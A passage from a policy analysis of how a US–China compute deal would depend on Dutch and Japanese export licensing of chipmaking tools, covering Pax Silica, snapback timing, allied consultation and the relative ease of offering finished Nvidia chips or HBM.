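The Netherlands opposes the MATCH Act but belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group that Washington launched in December 2025 to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce dependence on China. Japan and South Korea were among the first members. Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands on 23 June 2026, on a trip during which he also lobbied against the bill (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). The EU, Germany and Greece have also joined (Evertiq, *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare*, 2026).

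Pax Silica would be a convenient place to consult allies about relief, because most of the governments whose licences matter already meet there. But it does not appear to commit members to a common licensing policy, and the Dutch evidently did not think joining obliged them to accept one. It would also be an awkward place to discuss selling more to China, because its members formed it to depend less on China.

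### If The Hague refuses

Suppose Washington promises that SMIC may buy ten DUV immersion machines once China has opened its chip factories to inspectors. China complies and the United States withdraws its objection, but the Dutch minister turns down ASML's application to export them. Beijing has exposed its factories and received nothing. American officials could say they had done everything in their power, but Beijing would probably call it a broken promise, and might suspect Washington of privately asking for the refusal.

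The Hague might well approve the sale of these machines, given what ASML earns in China. However, its stated reason for controlling them was that they could contribute to advanced military applications, and a Chinese promise about AI training would not remove that concern. The argument that the Netherlands must decide for itself also applies when Washington wants a sale approved. The Hague would be much more likely to refuse sales of extreme ultraviolet machines, which it has kept from China through several changes of government.

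American negotiators would do better to get written Dutch agreement on specific tool models before offering them to China. They could instead promise only to withdraw their own objection, but Beijing would offer less for that than for the tools themselves. The earlier illustrative schedule releases older tools only after the eighteenth month, which would leave time to seek Dutch agreement. The deal could also name a substitute, such as additional memory, in case a foreign licence has not arrived by a set date.

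### If Washington relaxes its tool controls first

If the United States let its companies sell more chipmaking tools to China without consulting its allies, ASML would lose little at first, because no American company makes comparable lithography machines. It might even gain if Chinese factories expanded and needed more of these machines. Tokyo Electron would be more exposed, since it competes with Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and deposition.

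American companies would reply that they were only recovering sales they had lost. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, complains in a statement published by Senate Democrats that American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". Some of Tokyo Electron's Chinese sales exist because Lam cannot compete for them. But Japan also restricted its own companies at Washington's request in 2023. If relief let American firms sell types of equipment that Japanese firms could not, Japan would have a reasonable grievance.

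If the United States loosened its export rules, Japan and the Netherlands would probably loosen theirs too, which would make the relief much harder to withdraw. Suppose each of the three countries allows China to buy 20 additional chipmaking tools a year. After two years, China has 120. If inspectors then find a forbidden training run and the United States stops its sales, the other two countries can still deliver 40 a year. The United States could extend its jurisdiction to their tools, but if it first gave them 150 days to comply, as the MATCH Act does, China could receive another 16 and would keep all the earlier ones.

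Japan's controls took effect nine and a half months after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch controls nearly eleven months after. Meanwhile, China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. Some of the increase came from older orders that ASML could fill because other customers had delayed theirs, but Chinese factories clearly had time to stock up. A snapback of the controls that depended on similar negotiations would be too slow to deter a 90-day training run.

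### What allies would want in return

The allies' most open demand is to be consulted. They have already seen Washington and Beijing bargain over a European company. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of parts. After the Busan meeting, the White House announced that China would let the exports resume. Europe benefited, but the Dutch were not part of those talks. In a compute deal, the Dutch could be asked to license machines as well as accept the result.

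Consultation would slow the negotiations, make leaks more likely and give each supplier a chance to demand something in return. The United States has little choice but to consult allies about tools, because an ally it had ignored could refuse a licence. It need not consult every government about every item, since the Dutch, for example, do not license exports of Korean memory.

Allied governments would also want their companies to get a fair share of any sales. A fixed quota for each country's companies would be hard to negotiate, especially when only one country makes a given machine. It would be simpler for all the governments to allow sales of the same class of tool on the same day and let Chinese factories choose their suppliers. American companies might object that this would reward competitors that had kept selling when they could not.

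Washington should want its allies to adopt the same snapback, but they would have their own conditions. A Dutch minister who stopped ASML's deliveries because of a finding by US and Chinese inspectors might have to defend the decision in parliament or in court, and would need to see the evidence. The allies could agree in advance to suspend new licences within, say, two weeks of a confirmed breach. They could also suspend servicing of machines already in China.

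The Dutch would probably also ask for help against retaliation. French President Emmanuel Macron said on 2 December that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. He did not name the source of the pressure, and the Dutch could face it from either Washington or Beijing. If China answered a snapback by withholding rare earths from European factories, the Dutch government would be tempted to resume sales early. Shared stocks of magnets would make its promise to halt sales more credible.

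### Why finished chips are easier to offer

Negotiators could avoid most of the need for allied consent by leaving chipmaking tools out of the deal. Washington can license Nvidia's chips for China without asking The Hague or Tokyo. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but H200s bound for China already pass through the United States for testing. Their memory is Korean, but SK Hynix and Samsung supply it for Nvidia's processors rather than selling it to a Chinese buyer. Washington had a rule in place the month after it announced the H200 relief. It could stop new shipments just as quickly, and no foreign competitor sells an equivalent chip to replace them.

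This is a strong practical argument for starting with chips, or with computing power rented from American companies. A wider arrangement such as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, in which suppliers would sell only to countries that met common safeguards, would need allied consent from the start. But the offers Washington can make most easily are not the ones Beijing has wanted most. Beijing has rationed the H200 and asked for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM may be a useful compromise because the relief would probably need no second licence, though Washington would still have to coordinate with Seoul to maintain quotas and stop deliveries after a breach.

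By selling chips alone, the United States could also lose some allied support. It would be collecting a 25% duty on Nvidia's sales to China while pressing the Netherlands to give up much of ASML's business there. Dutch and Japanese officials could reasonably ask why their companies should keep giving up sales. If their governments enforced export controls less strictly, China could get better chipmaking tools without accepting any limit on compute.
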